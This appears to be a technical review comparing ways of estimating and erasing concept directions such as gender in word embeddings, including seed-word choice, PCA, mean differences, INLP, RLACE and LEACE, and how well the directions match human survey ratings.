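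The formula assumes that both lists contain the same kind of word. If names and gendered pairs were interchangeable, we might expect a cosine nearer to 0.91 than to 0.81 with ten on each side. Names may also carry information about age or ethnicity, though they are noisier too, because nothing cancels within a pair of names. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) cites work by Sedoc and Ungar in which names and pronouns gave different subspaces, some of which represented age instead of gender, a problem that adding more names would not solve.

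### Tests that favour their own words

Dev and Phillips ran two versions of the coherence test, one with gendered word pairs and one with names. Each direction did best on the version that used its own kind of word:

| Direction removed | Coherence test with gendered pairs | Coherence test with names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| From gendered pairs | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| From names | 0.943 | 0.999 |

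Dev and Phillips changed the words and the method together, but we can partly separate the two effects. On the test with gendered pairs, the mean difference of those same pairs would have scored exactly 1, as the algebra above shows. Paired PCA on the same words scored 0.996, so changing only the method would lower the score by 0.004. The mean difference of names scored 0.943, so changing only the words would lower it by 0.057, about fourteen times as much.

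This calculation compares only paired PCA and the mean difference, which tend to agree when the pairs are good; a classifier could differ more. In the comparison by Rathore and colleagues, the classifier scored 0.040 lower on the coherence test than the mean difference of the same names, a gap close to the effect of changing the words.

A direction doesn't always do best on a test that uses the words it was built from. Dev and Phillips also used an analogy test with questions such as "man is to woman as doctor is to what?", where only plurals and synonyms of "doctor" count as correct. The questions use the gendered pairs, but removing the direction built from names raised the score from 0.128 to 0.291, slightly more than removing the direction built from the pairs, which raised it to 0.283.

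### How one pair changes the scores

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of a single gender pair affects the measured bias of 320 professions. They used each of the ten pairs in turn and recorded whether each profession counted as male or female. One measure of bias was the dot product of a profession's vector with the difference between the pair's vectors, after scaling all vectors to length one. They also used RIPA and a measure based on Gonen and Goldberg's count of male-leaning neighbours.

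The kappa coefficient measures agreement between the ten pairs on the gender of each profession, and is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.45 for the dot product, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour measure. With RIPA, "surgeon" was male according to she–he and female according to woman–man. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same gender for all ten pairs under the dot product or RIPA.

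This is roughly what we would expect from the angles between the pairs. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two concept directions at an angle of θ degrees would give opposite signs to a fraction θ/180 of them, or a third at 60 degrees. If each pair labelled half of the professions female, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that two pairs gave different labels to 27% of them.

Switching the seed pair often changes professions' scores by a large amount, so small changes in almost neutral professions probably don't explain all the reversed signs. When Zhang and colleagues switched from one pair to another, 66% of RIPA scores moved by more than one standard deviation, whereas two unrelated, normally distributed scores would differ by that much 48% of the time. Either professions' scores vary more than those of ordinary words, or some pairs shift many professions the same way. A shared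 shift would change many signs but leave the order of the professions largely intact, so rankings may be more reliable than the labels "male" and "female".

The best pair also depends on the words we want to measure. For 26 animal words, such as "lioness" and "rooster", the dot product's agreement with the correct gender was 0.54 for she–he but only 0.08 for female–male. For character traits that a 1974 psychological questionnaire lists as masculine or feminine, mother–father did best, at 0.45, and girl–boy did slightly worse than chance, at −0.08.

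Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of word pair matters more than the formula, because the dot product and RIPA had an average kappa of 0.83 when they used the same pair, much higher than the agreement between different pairs. But these two formulas differ only in whether the vectors are first scaled to length one, so we should expect them to agree. The dot product and the neighbour measure are less alike, and their agreement on the same pair was only 0.48, about the same as the agreement between different pairs under the dot product.

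The study also can't compare PCA, averages and classifiers, because all three return the same direction for a single pair. It is strong evidence that one pair is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the choice of seed words or the method matters more with ten pairs.

### Seed lists from published research

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. They trained 20 skip-gram embeddings on each of four sets of texts: New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two sets of book reviews. Each embedding used a bootstrap sample, which is a new corpus made by drawing documents at random from the original one. The variation among the 20 shows how much a result depends on the particular documents in the corpus.

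One study gives the example of a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. The study took six published lists of female words and measured how similar each was to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results for romance, but their results for history and biography varied widely. Some lists showed no clear difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. One of the six contained stereotypes, such as "nanny" and "librarians", so we should expect it to behave differently from a list of words that are female by definition.

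They also measured how well a direction separates the two lists that defined it. After ranking the whole vocabulary along the direction, they took the difference between the two lists' average ranks and scaled it from 0 to 1. They call this score coherence, but it is unrelated to the Embedding Coherence Test. With the mean difference on the Wikipedia vectors, family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. A published pair of lists with rarer words, such as "sororal" and "fraternal", scored 0.375. Lists of Black and White surnames scored 0.050, partly because both included "Harris" and "Robinson", and no method can give the same name two different ranks.

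The effect of the seed words can also depend on the method. Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners in the ten gender pairs and ran paired PCA again on the New York Times vectors. With the original pairs, one component dominated, with "herself", "her" and "she" at one end and "himself" and "his" at the other. With the shuffled pairs, no component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all at the same end. Shuffling would not have changed the mean difference, because each group still contained the same words.

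Shuffling the social class pairs, such as richest–poorest, increased the share of variance explained by the first principal component. This may be because shuffled partners differ in grammar as well as class, which adds another large source of variation. A high share of explained variance is therefore not a reliable sign that the words are well paired.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the programs from scratch and reproduced most of these results. In their shuffled version, "she" and "his" ranked next to each other at the top of the list. However, one result varied by dataset. Antoniak and Mimno had found that the first component explained less variance when the two lists had similar average vectors, with a correlation of −0.67 in the Wikipedia vectors. The replication also found a negative trend for Wikipedia and the New York Times, but almost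 no trend, or a slightly positive one, for the book reviews.

Van der Togt and colleagues calculated the separation scores with both the mean difference and paired PCA, and the scores varied across the seed word lists in a similar way. This is modest evidence that the choice of seed words mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

### Word frequency

The same seed words can give a different direction if their frequencies change. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Double-Hard Debias* by training GloVe on a corpus of about a billion words, then training it again after doubling the number of sentences that contained "boy". The length of the boy–girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman. The cosines between boy–girl and the other gender pairs also changed more than those among the other pairs. Doubling the number of sentences with "daughter"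 had a similar effect on daughter–son.

This shows that frequency can rotate a gender direction, but it is weaker evidence that the rotation is large. A change in length has no effect once we scale the direction to length one, and doubling a word's frequency is a large intervention. Retraining may also change the vectors somewhat even with the same text. The 1.8% for man–woman gives a rough idea of how much, but several retrainings without the extra sentences would have been a better baseline.

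Removing one principal component of the vocabulary before the gender direction, as Wang and colleagues propose, had a modest effect. With 500 male-leaning and 500 female-leaning words, removing only the gender direction from GloVe reduced the accuracy of k-means clustering from 100% to 62.1%, and removing the component as well reduced it to 55.5%. Some improvement was expected, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the component by its effect on a clustering test with the same number of words. With 1,000 words of each kind, removing the component still reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 59.5%.

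WEAT scores hardly changed. For career and family words, the score was 1.81 in the original vectors, 1.55 with the gender direction removed and 1.53 with both directions removed.

Wang and colleagues also trained a program to work out which person a pronoun refers to. With the original vectors, it scored 29.0 points higher on sentences that matched gender stereotypes than on those that contradicted them. Removing the gender direction from every word reduced the gap to 10.4 points, and the two-step method reduced it to 7.7. The extra step seems to help, but frequency is less clearly the reason, because they chose which component to remove without checking how closely it followed word frequency. In word2vec, they removed the eighth component instead of the second.

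Frequency counts on the side of the words, since switching methods doesn't remove a frequency difference that all the seed pairs share.

### What newer studies vary

Most recent work still uses one method with one list of seed words. An and colleagues ran PCA on nine gender pairs in their language models. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trains a support vector machine on 60 pairs of gendered words in a Dutch version of BERT. If the two studies gave different results, we couldn't tell whether the method, the words, the language or the model caused the difference. Even translating a list changes it, since the Dutch word "zij" can mean "she" or "they".

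Kresin and colleagues compared three embeddings, but they also used only one method with gender pairs. They assumed that the difference vectors have a mean of zero, which can't be true if the pairs share a gender direction. Their results would therefore be easier to interpret if they had also tried the mean difference.

*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) compares several directions from the same pairs and reports that the first principal component of the differences isn't always the one that best separates the words in the pairs. It measures separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen word from one group scores higher than one from the other. Choosing the component with the highest AUC combines PCA with a classifier's aim of separating the groups. The chosen component then needs testing on new words, because with few pairs an irrelevant component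 could separate the original words by chance.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) comes closer to a full comparison. It uses the mean difference, Fisher's discriminant and a support vector machine to estimate the direction between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns. It applies all three methods to vectors from controlled contexts and from natural ones, where a noun's meaning can interfere with its grammatical gender. This design can test whether a method's result depends on context, but testing whether it depends on the seed words would require several lists of nouns.

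### Short lists and long lists

For short lists, the evidence suggests that the choice of words matters more than the method. Directions from single pairs are about 60 degrees apart, and the she − he direction is about 40 degrees from the directions that longer lists give. In Dev and Phillips's results, changing the words mattered much more than switching between paired PCA and the mean difference. In theory, the methods should also nearly agree on a short list if each word differs from its group's average in its own way.

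The method should matter more, relative to the seed words, as the list grows. Adding more words of the same kind makes the directions from two lists more similar, but it doesn't make a classifier's direction match the mean difference, because the two methods treat variation within the groups differently. Dufter and Schütze's results fit this prediction, since their classifiers had an advantage with long word lists but not with short ones. However, the tasks also differed, so list size may not be the only reason.

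Differences between kinds of seed words can remain even in long lists. A thousand names would probably still carry more information about age and ethnicity than a few pronouns do. So the choice between names and pronouns could matter as much as the choice of method, even when the lists are long enough to average out almost all the random variation between words.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

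A better test would try every method with every seed list in every embedding. The methods could be pooled PCA, paired PCA, the mean difference and a classifier, and the seed lists could be pronouns, family words, titles and names. The lists should be the same length and contain words of similar frequency. Names have no true partners, so paired PCA could use many random pairings of them. The embeddings should come from several corpora and training programs.

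Resampling would show how much of the variation is noise. We could train each kind of embedding on 20 bootstrap samples, as Antoniak and Mimno did, and draw random subsets from each seed list. With four methods, four lists and three kinds of embedding, this gives 960 directions before we draw any subsets. Van der Togt and colleagues trained their embeddings on an ordinary desktop processor, so an experiment of this size on similar corpora should be feasible.

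For each direction, we would measure bias on words that appear in none of the seed lists and divide the variation in the scores into parts:

score = average + method + list + embedding + interactions + noise

The method term is how much a method raises or lowers the score on average across all lists and embeddings, and the list term is the equivalent for a seed list. If the list term varied more than the method term, the choice of seed words would matter more. We should also compare the directions by their cosines, since two different directions can get the same score. Some tests should not rely on averages, because averages favour the mean difference.

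The interactions between method and list would show whether the best method depends on the list. For example, shuffling the gender pairs damaged the paired PCA direction but would not have changed the mean difference. If such interactions were large, recommending one method for every list would make little sense, and researchers would have to test the combination of method and list they planned to use.

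## Which direction to remove in order to erase a concept

The choice of direction matters most when we edit the vectors, and we can calculate how much of a concept each choice leaves behind.

### The gap that remains

Removal by projection along a unit vector u changes the gap Δ between the group averages in the same way as it changes each word:

Δ' = Δ − (u·Δ)u = (I − uuᵀ)Δ

Removing a direction u leaves a gap of length ‖Δ‖ sin θ between the group averages, where Δ is the original difference between them and θ is the angle between u and Δ. The gap is zero only when u lies along Δ, so the mean-difference direction is the only single direction whose removal makes the averages equal.

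How well a classifier can use the remaining gap depends on how much the words vary within each group. For the eight words from "queen" to "boy", with Δ = (3, 3) and W = diag(9, 1), the best linear classifier separates the groups by √(ΔᵀW⁻¹Δ) = √(1 + 9) = 3.16 within-group standard deviations. Removing a direction leaves only one line in the plane, so the separation afterwards is the gap along that line divided by the standard deviation along it. The last column counts the words that the best boundary classifies correctly:

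| Direction removed | Gap left | Separation left | Words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 3.16 | 8 |
| Pooled PCA | 2.14 | 1.74 | 7 |
| Paired PCA, independent partners | 1.51 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 2.65 | 0.89 | 6 |
| Mean difference | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the classifier direction leaves the widest gap between the male and female words, but the variation in rank also remains and obscures most of that gap. Removing the pooled PCA direction mainly removes rank, which had made gender hard to read, so a new classifier still gets seven of the eight words right. Removing the mean difference gives the two words in each pair, such as "queen" and "king", identical vectors, because every pair in this example differs by exactly Δ.

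### Hard Debiasing

Gender is part of the meaning of "queen" and "father", so Bolukbasi and colleagues did not project every word. Their procedure, Hard Debiasing, has two steps once the gender direction g is known:

1. Neutralise: remove the component along g from every word that should be neutral, and scale the result back to length one.
2. Equalise: give the two words of each listed pair the same vector outside g, and place them at equal distances on either side of zero along g.

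For a word w in a pair with mean μ, the second step gives

w' = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

where the subscript g marks the component along g, and ν = μ − μ_g. Suppose that the three coordinates of a vector are gender, family and law, with "grandmother" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" at (0, 0.8, 0.6). Equalising moves them to (0.52, 0.8, 0.3) and (−0.52, 0.8, 0.3). A neutralised word such as "babysit" has no gender coordinate and is now equally similar to both.

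But "grandmother" has acquired half of the legal sense that only "grandfather" had. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation". They also tested a softer version that aims to preserve the similarities between words, but it was less effective at reducing stereotypes.

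The procedure also needs a list of words that should keep their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to find 218 gendered words among 26,377 common ones, then trained an SVM to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million entries in the Google News embedding. The SVM's F-score was only 0.627, so the list probably contains many mistakes. The procedure removes gender from any gendered word the list misses and leaves the bias in any neutral word it wrongly includes.

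Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical before the edit and 6% after it. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard similarity and analogy tests barely moved. These improvements are real, but they concern how neutral words relate to gendered pairs, which the procedure corrects by construction. Gonen and Goldberg found that the neutral words still clustered by gender after the edit.

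### Why INLP takes so many rounds

INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction, edits every word. Each round closes only part of the gap, because the classifier direction usually differs from the mean difference. If θ_i is the angle between the i-th direction and the gap that remains before that round, the gap after n rounds has length

‖Δ‖ · sin θ_1 · sin θ_2 · … · sin θ_n

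Ten rounds leave 24% of the gap if every angle is 60 degrees, and 35 rounds leave 59% if every angle is 80 degrees. Accuracy can fall faster than the gap because INLP first removes the directions that best predict gender. In the eight-word example, one round leaves 62% of the gap but only 28% of the separation.

After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a linear classifier did no better than chance at predicting gender. The gender clusters also broke up, with a measure of how well k-means clusters matched the gender labels falling from 100% to 0.31%. But the correlation between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network could still recover the labels with 85.0% accuracy.

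Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the mean difference from the same vectors instead. One projection reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. With neutral words as a third class, they removed two mean differences and reached 34.2%, where guessing gives a third. INLP needed 12 rounds for a similar result. They also compared the side effects of the two methods:

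| Test | Mean difference | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Changes among 120 nearest neighbours of random words | 8 | 43 |
| Changes among 66 nearest neighbours of first names | 24 | 56 |
| Gender accuracy of a small neural network | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.745 | 0.734 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (0.373 before) | 0.385 | 0.489 |

Most of INLP's improvement in the last row comes from removing dimensions of any kind, rather than from removing subtler forms of gender that distorted similarities. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed 35 random directions, agreement with the human ratings rose to 0.447 on average. Removing the mean difference and then 34 random directions raised it to 0.478. Removing random directions after the mean difference also matched INLP's WEAT score for career and family words. This is strong evidence that INLP's later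 rounds have little to do with gender.

### RLACE and the number of dimensions

INLP seemed to show that gender has dozens or hundreds of dimensions, yet removing one direction can stop every linear classifier from working. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found the same thing by treating erasure as a game between a classifier and a projection:

min_θ max_P Σ_n ℓ(y_n, θᵀP x_n)

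The classifier's weights θ minimise the prediction loss ℓ, while the projection P removes k directions to maximise it. INLP optimises only the classifier, then removes the resulting direction. The minimax game also optimises the projection, against a classifier that can adapt to each removal.

Solving the game directly is difficult because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore allows P to be any average of projection matrices during optimisation. It alternates between small steps that improve θ and small steps that improve P.

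On GloVe, RLACE brought accuracy down to almost 50% by removing one direction, while INLP had not reached that level after 20. The difference was just as clear on short biographies encoded by BERT, where the task was to predict a person's profession. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5%:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
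| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Gender can be readable from many directions even if we need to remove only one. Suppose that Δ is (1, 1, …, 1) in 300 dimensions. The groups then differ in every coordinate, so each coordinate contains some information about gender. Removing the coordinates one by one would take 300 rounds, but removing the direction of Δ closes all 300 gaps at once. The number of INLP rounds therefore reflects how poorly the classifier directions match Δ.

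Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out when INLP is optimal. For objectives based on covariance, the direction that captures a concept best is also the best one to remove, and INLP finds it. For least-squares prediction, the two differ. If the rows of X are the word vectors and y contains the labels, the predictor points along (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the best direction to remove is Xᵀy. With two groups and centred data, Xᵀy points along the mean difference Δ. A very strong penalty on squared weights would turn the classifier's direction to Δ, so INLP would then need only about one round.

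"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" overstates its result when it concludes that removing a one-dimensional subspace exhaustively removes the gender concept. The averages of any two groups differ by a single vector, so removing one direction would be enough to stop linear classifiers from telling the groups apart, even if the words were divided at random. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy after RLACE.

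In their experiments, removing up to ten principal components of the ten gender pairs had no significant effect on accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier INLP experiments on the same words, where removing the ten difference vectors themselves reduced accuracy to 80.7%. Ten components of ten difference vectors should span the same space as the vectors. Centring the differences before PCA could explain the discrepancy, though this is only an inference. The test needs repeating without centring before it counts as evidence against paired PCA.

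### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves the general rule behind these results. For any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, a linear classifier can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector.

If the groups have equal averages, no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. Replacing each word's embedding with its group's average cannot increase the classifier's loss, and it makes all the embeddings identical, so a constant guess does just as well. If the averages differ, a linear classifier can beat the best constant guess under logistic loss, because starting from that guess and changing the weights slightly along the difference between the averages lowers the loss.

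Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. For two groups, its formula reduces to

x' = x − Δ · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·Δ), with w = W⁻¹Δ

where μ is the average of all the words. The vector w is Fisher's discriminant, so LEACE measures a word's gender along the classifier direction but moves the word along the mean difference. Ordinary removal of the mean difference uses Δ for both purposes.

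In the eight-word example, μ is (1.5, 1.5), and we can take w = (1, 9), which gives w·Δ = 30. For "queen" at (6, 4), w·(x − μ) is 4.5 + 22.5 = 27. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.9Δ, or (2.7, 2.7), which moves the word to (3.3, 1.3). For "king" the same product is −3, so LEACE adds 0.1Δ, and "king" also ends up at (3.3, 1.3).

The step from "woman" to "queen", originally (6, 0), becomes (3, −3) if we project out the mean difference and (5.4, −0.6) under LEACE. LEACE preserves rank much better, but it distorts age more. The step from "girl" to "woman", originally (0, 2), becomes (−1, 1) after ordinary removal and (−1.8, 0.2) under LEACE. The trade is worthwhile on average because rank varies more than age. If each edit leaves the overall average where it was, these are the mean squared changes:

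| Edit | Mean squared change | Closes the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove classifier direction | 3.84 | No |
| LEACE | 6.30 | Yes |
| Remove mean difference | 9.50 | Yes |
| Remove pooled PCA direction | 11.84 | No |

Ordinary projection moves each word to the nearest point on the line perpendicular to Δ, but that isn't the only line that closes the gap between the group averages. LEACE moves the words parallel to Δ onto the line perpendicular to w, which is closer to them on average. The two edits are the same when the vectors vary equally in every direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a version of this for steering, showing that erasing a concept with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE.

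On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to that of guessing and lowered the accuracy of profession prediction from 79.3% to 77.3%. Its advantage over INLP is larger for concepts with many classes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

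Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with an ordinary projection, spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes all the gaps between group averages. They erased parts of speech at every layer of seven language models and measured how many bits the models needed per byte of text, where fewer is better. LLaMA-7B needed 0.69 bits before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. Removing random directions made no difference. SAL hurt performance more than LEACE in all seven models, although this may be partly because it lacks a constant shift. LEACE can lengthen vectors, and at some layers they grew uncontrollably. The researchers fixed this by mixing in some of the ordinary projection.

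PCA can still find the direction to remove when the concept is the largest source of variance. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) examined embeddings of Swiss court summaries, in which the first principal component separated German texts from French ones. However, removing principal components from document embeddings improved results less consistently than LEACE did and greatly reduced scores on a general benchmark.

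### The limits of equal averages

A linear boundary can classify most words correctly even when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose that, after erasure, four female words lie at 1 and a fifth at −4, while four male words lie at −1 and a fifth at 4. Both averages are zero, but a boundary at zero classifies eight of the ten words correctly. Logistic regression would not find it, because the two outliers offset the other eight words. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing each average with a multidimensional median, which resists outliers, but calculating it exactly in 300 dimensions takes too much computation.

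The averages can also be equal overall but differ within a subset. If female nurses lie at 1 and male nurses at −1, while female surgeons lie at −1 and male surgeons at 1, the overall averages for women and men can match even though the two groups are separated within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each class of a task. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues calculated a separate mean difference for each profession.

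This may explain a weakness in the LEACE results. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier identified their profession correctly, combined over all professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors.

Erasure can also fail on new words, because the guarantee holds exactly only for the words used to calculate the edit. The averages of a short seed list are only estimates. Suppose that a typical word lies as far from its group's average as the two averages lie from each other, and that the words' deviations are independent. With n words in each group, the error in the estimated gap is about √(2/n) times as long as the true gap. Removing the estimated mean difference would then leave 41% of the true gap with ten words in each group and 4% with a thousand.

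A fair test of an edit therefore needs new words and a new classifier. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses separate data to fit each edit, train a classifier on the edited embeddings and test that classifier. It also shows why weakening a concept direction doesn't erase the concept. If an edit multiplies a coordinate by 0.1, a new classifier can recover the same score by multiplying its weight on that coordinate by ten.

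Scaling the edited vectors to length one can undo the result, even for the original words. For example, if the edited female words lie at 2 and −2 on a line and the male words at 3, −1 and −2, each group averages zero. After scaling, the female average is still zero, but the male average is −1/3. Anyone who normalises the vectors should therefore do so before the erasure, and check the averages again if they normalise again afterwards.

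### Nonlinear traces

If the female words lie at 3 and −3 and the male words at 1 and −1, the averages are equal, but a word's distance from zero still reveals its gender, and a neural network can learn this rule. On one dataset in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy only from 88.0% to 84.5%. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced it to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they also lowered accuracy on the main task from 75.8% to 73.9%.

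The simplest extension of LEACE is to also remove differences in variance. *MANCE* (2026) applies LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the groups' variances differ most. Removing more directions erased no more of the concept and began to damage other information. Some nonlinear traces of the concept remain, so MANCE then targets them with a gradual procedure.

Another approach transforms each group differently so that both end up with the same covariance matrix. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) warns that this can add information about the labels, because each transformation leaves its own pattern in the data. The paper therefore also uses an approximate version that can edit a vector without knowing its label.

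*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) gradually removes nonlinear information about a concept and tracks how much useful information disappears with it. Less was lost with vectors from more capable models, which keep different attributes more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions that would guarantee complete erasure. Its method trains a network to compress each vector into a code and rebuild the vector from the code and the concept label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept from the code. Trained networks are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly.

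Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every possible classifier without destroying other information is intractable in general, since the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using linearly edited vectors only with linear classifiers, which is the safest course until a method has a guarantee that holds in practice.

### Keeping the meaning we want

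LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but it doesn't account for which differences matter to us. SPLINCE, a 2025 successor, removes the covariance between the vectors and the concept while also preserving their covariance with a chosen task (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, 2026).

When SPLINCE erases gender from the eight words while preserving rank, it leaves the step from "woman" to "queen" at exactly (6, 0). The mean squared change is 6.5, slightly more than LEACE's 6.3. But this edit distorts age, because the step from "girl" to "woman" becomes (−2, 0), which now looks like a small loss of rank. SPLINCE also can't help if the task and the concept have the same direction, since no edit can both remove and preserve that direction.

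The conflict gets worse as the concept gains dimensions. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the concept to erase is an entire embedding. If every direction in the original vectors covaries even slightly with that embedding, exact LEACE removes them all and returns only zeros.

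## Which direction agrees best with human judgements

Sociologists and psychologists use concept directions to measure what people think, so they want to keep the associations that engineers try to erase. They judge a direction by whether the positions of words along it match people's survey answers, even if those answers are false. For example, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) note in *The Geometry of Culture* that music historians trace techno to African American artists in Detroit, but their survey respondents rated it as white music. The word vectors also placed techno at the white end, which made them accurate as a measure of opinion.

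### Gender, class and race

Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 59 words, such as "steak", "opera" and "nurse". Respondents rated the words from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, working class to upper class, and white to African American. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each word, weighting them by respondents' race, education and sex to make the sample more representative.

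They built each direction as a mean difference, from ten matched pairs for gender, eight for class (such as rich–poor) and up to six for race (such as African–European). These are the correlations between the survey averages and the words' positions:

| Embedding | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| FastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
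| word2vec, Google Books | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The method works well for gender in all four embeddings and moderately for class. For race, the result depends heavily on the training text. The researchers chose words that differ widely on the three scales, which makes high correlations easier to get.

A good overall correlation can hide failures within one kind of word. Kozlowski and colleagues also took pairs of words from the same domain whose ratings differed significantly, and counted how many the Google News vectors put in the right order. Guessing would score 50%:

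| Domain | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 95.2% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Sports | 87.9% | 96.4% | 77.4% |
| Clothes | 72.7% | 92.5% | 51.8% |
| Occupations | 91.7% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| All seven domains | 84.2% | 71.2% | 63.7% |

The race direction ordered first names perfectly but did worse than chance on occupations. Much of its correlation of 0.70 may therefore come from the names, which the researchers had picked as typical of Black or white Americans. The class direction did barely better than chance on occupations, though these are probably the words a sociologist would most want to rank by class.

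A researcher could also weight the pairs unequally, choosing the weights to predict the survey results. According to lecture slides on Complexity Explorer (2023), a weighted average raised the gender correlation in the Google News vectors from 0.869 to 0.928. If the weights were fitted to the same words used to measure the correlation, some of that gain was guaranteed. Kozlowski and colleagues kept equal weights because they also wanted to study texts from the early 1900s, and nobody can survey readers from that time.

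### Seventeen kinds of belief

*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared several methods on the same surveys. Joseph and Morgan asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as "doctor", "sister" and "thug", with 15 people rating each. The questions covered 17 dimensions: goodness, strength, activity, age, gender, five racial or ethnic groups, and seven institutions such as family and medicine. They added three older sets of ratings, including Bolukbasi and colleagues' ratings of the gender of occupations.

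They then tried combinations of twelve embeddings, several seed lists and seven measures. The average correlation with the surveys was 0.32. A regression showed how much each choice raised or lowered it:

- The concept had the largest effect. Associations with institutions were the easiest to measure, and gender was the only one of the traits (age, race and gender) that the vectors captured well.
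- The embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, though by less among embeddings with 300 dimensions. No embedding was best for everything.
- The seed words made little difference, with one large exception for gender.
- The measure made only a marginal difference.

The exception arose when Joseph and Morgan took their seed words from the labels on the survey's own scale, which for gender were "Always male" and "Always female". The gender seed words chosen this way gave a correlation about 0.5 lower than a list based on words like "he" and "she". Female–male was also the worst of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs at recognising stereotypes.

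Seed words otherwise mattered little, even though changing a seed pair easily reverses the sign of a bias score. Both findings can hold because most of those reversals came from single pairs, and a shift shared by all the words can reverse signs without changing a correlation.

The finding about measures is narrower than it sounds. Two of the seven used paired PCA, and the other five used averages of seed words in slightly different ways. One of the five, for example, compares a word's distance from the average male word with its distance from the average female word. If we square the distances, the comparison becomes

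‖w − m̄‖² − ‖w − f̄‖² = 2w·(f̄ − m̄) + constant

which ranks words exactly as the mean difference does. So the study is good evidence that paired PCA and averages agree about equally well with surveys. It doesn't cover pooled PCA or classifiers, and Joseph and Morgan deliberately left out methods that need ratings for training.

Why should the concept matter so much? The main reason seems to be how widely the survey averages were spread. Across the dimensions, this variance had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the embeddings did. Part of the effect is simple statistics. Suppose that the words' true average ratings have a standard deviation of σ, that people's answers about any one word have a standard deviation of s, and that n people rate each word. Even a perfect measure could then be expected to correlate with the survey at no more than

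√( σ² / (σ² + s²/n) )

With 15 raters and an s of 20 points out of 100, this limit is 0.97 when σ is 20 but only 0.70 when σ is 5. Errors in the embedding lower the correlation further, and they also have a larger effect when the words are close together.

The ranking of the concepts therefore depends on the words in the survey. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of identities with strong racial but weak gender associations might well reverse the positions of race and gender.

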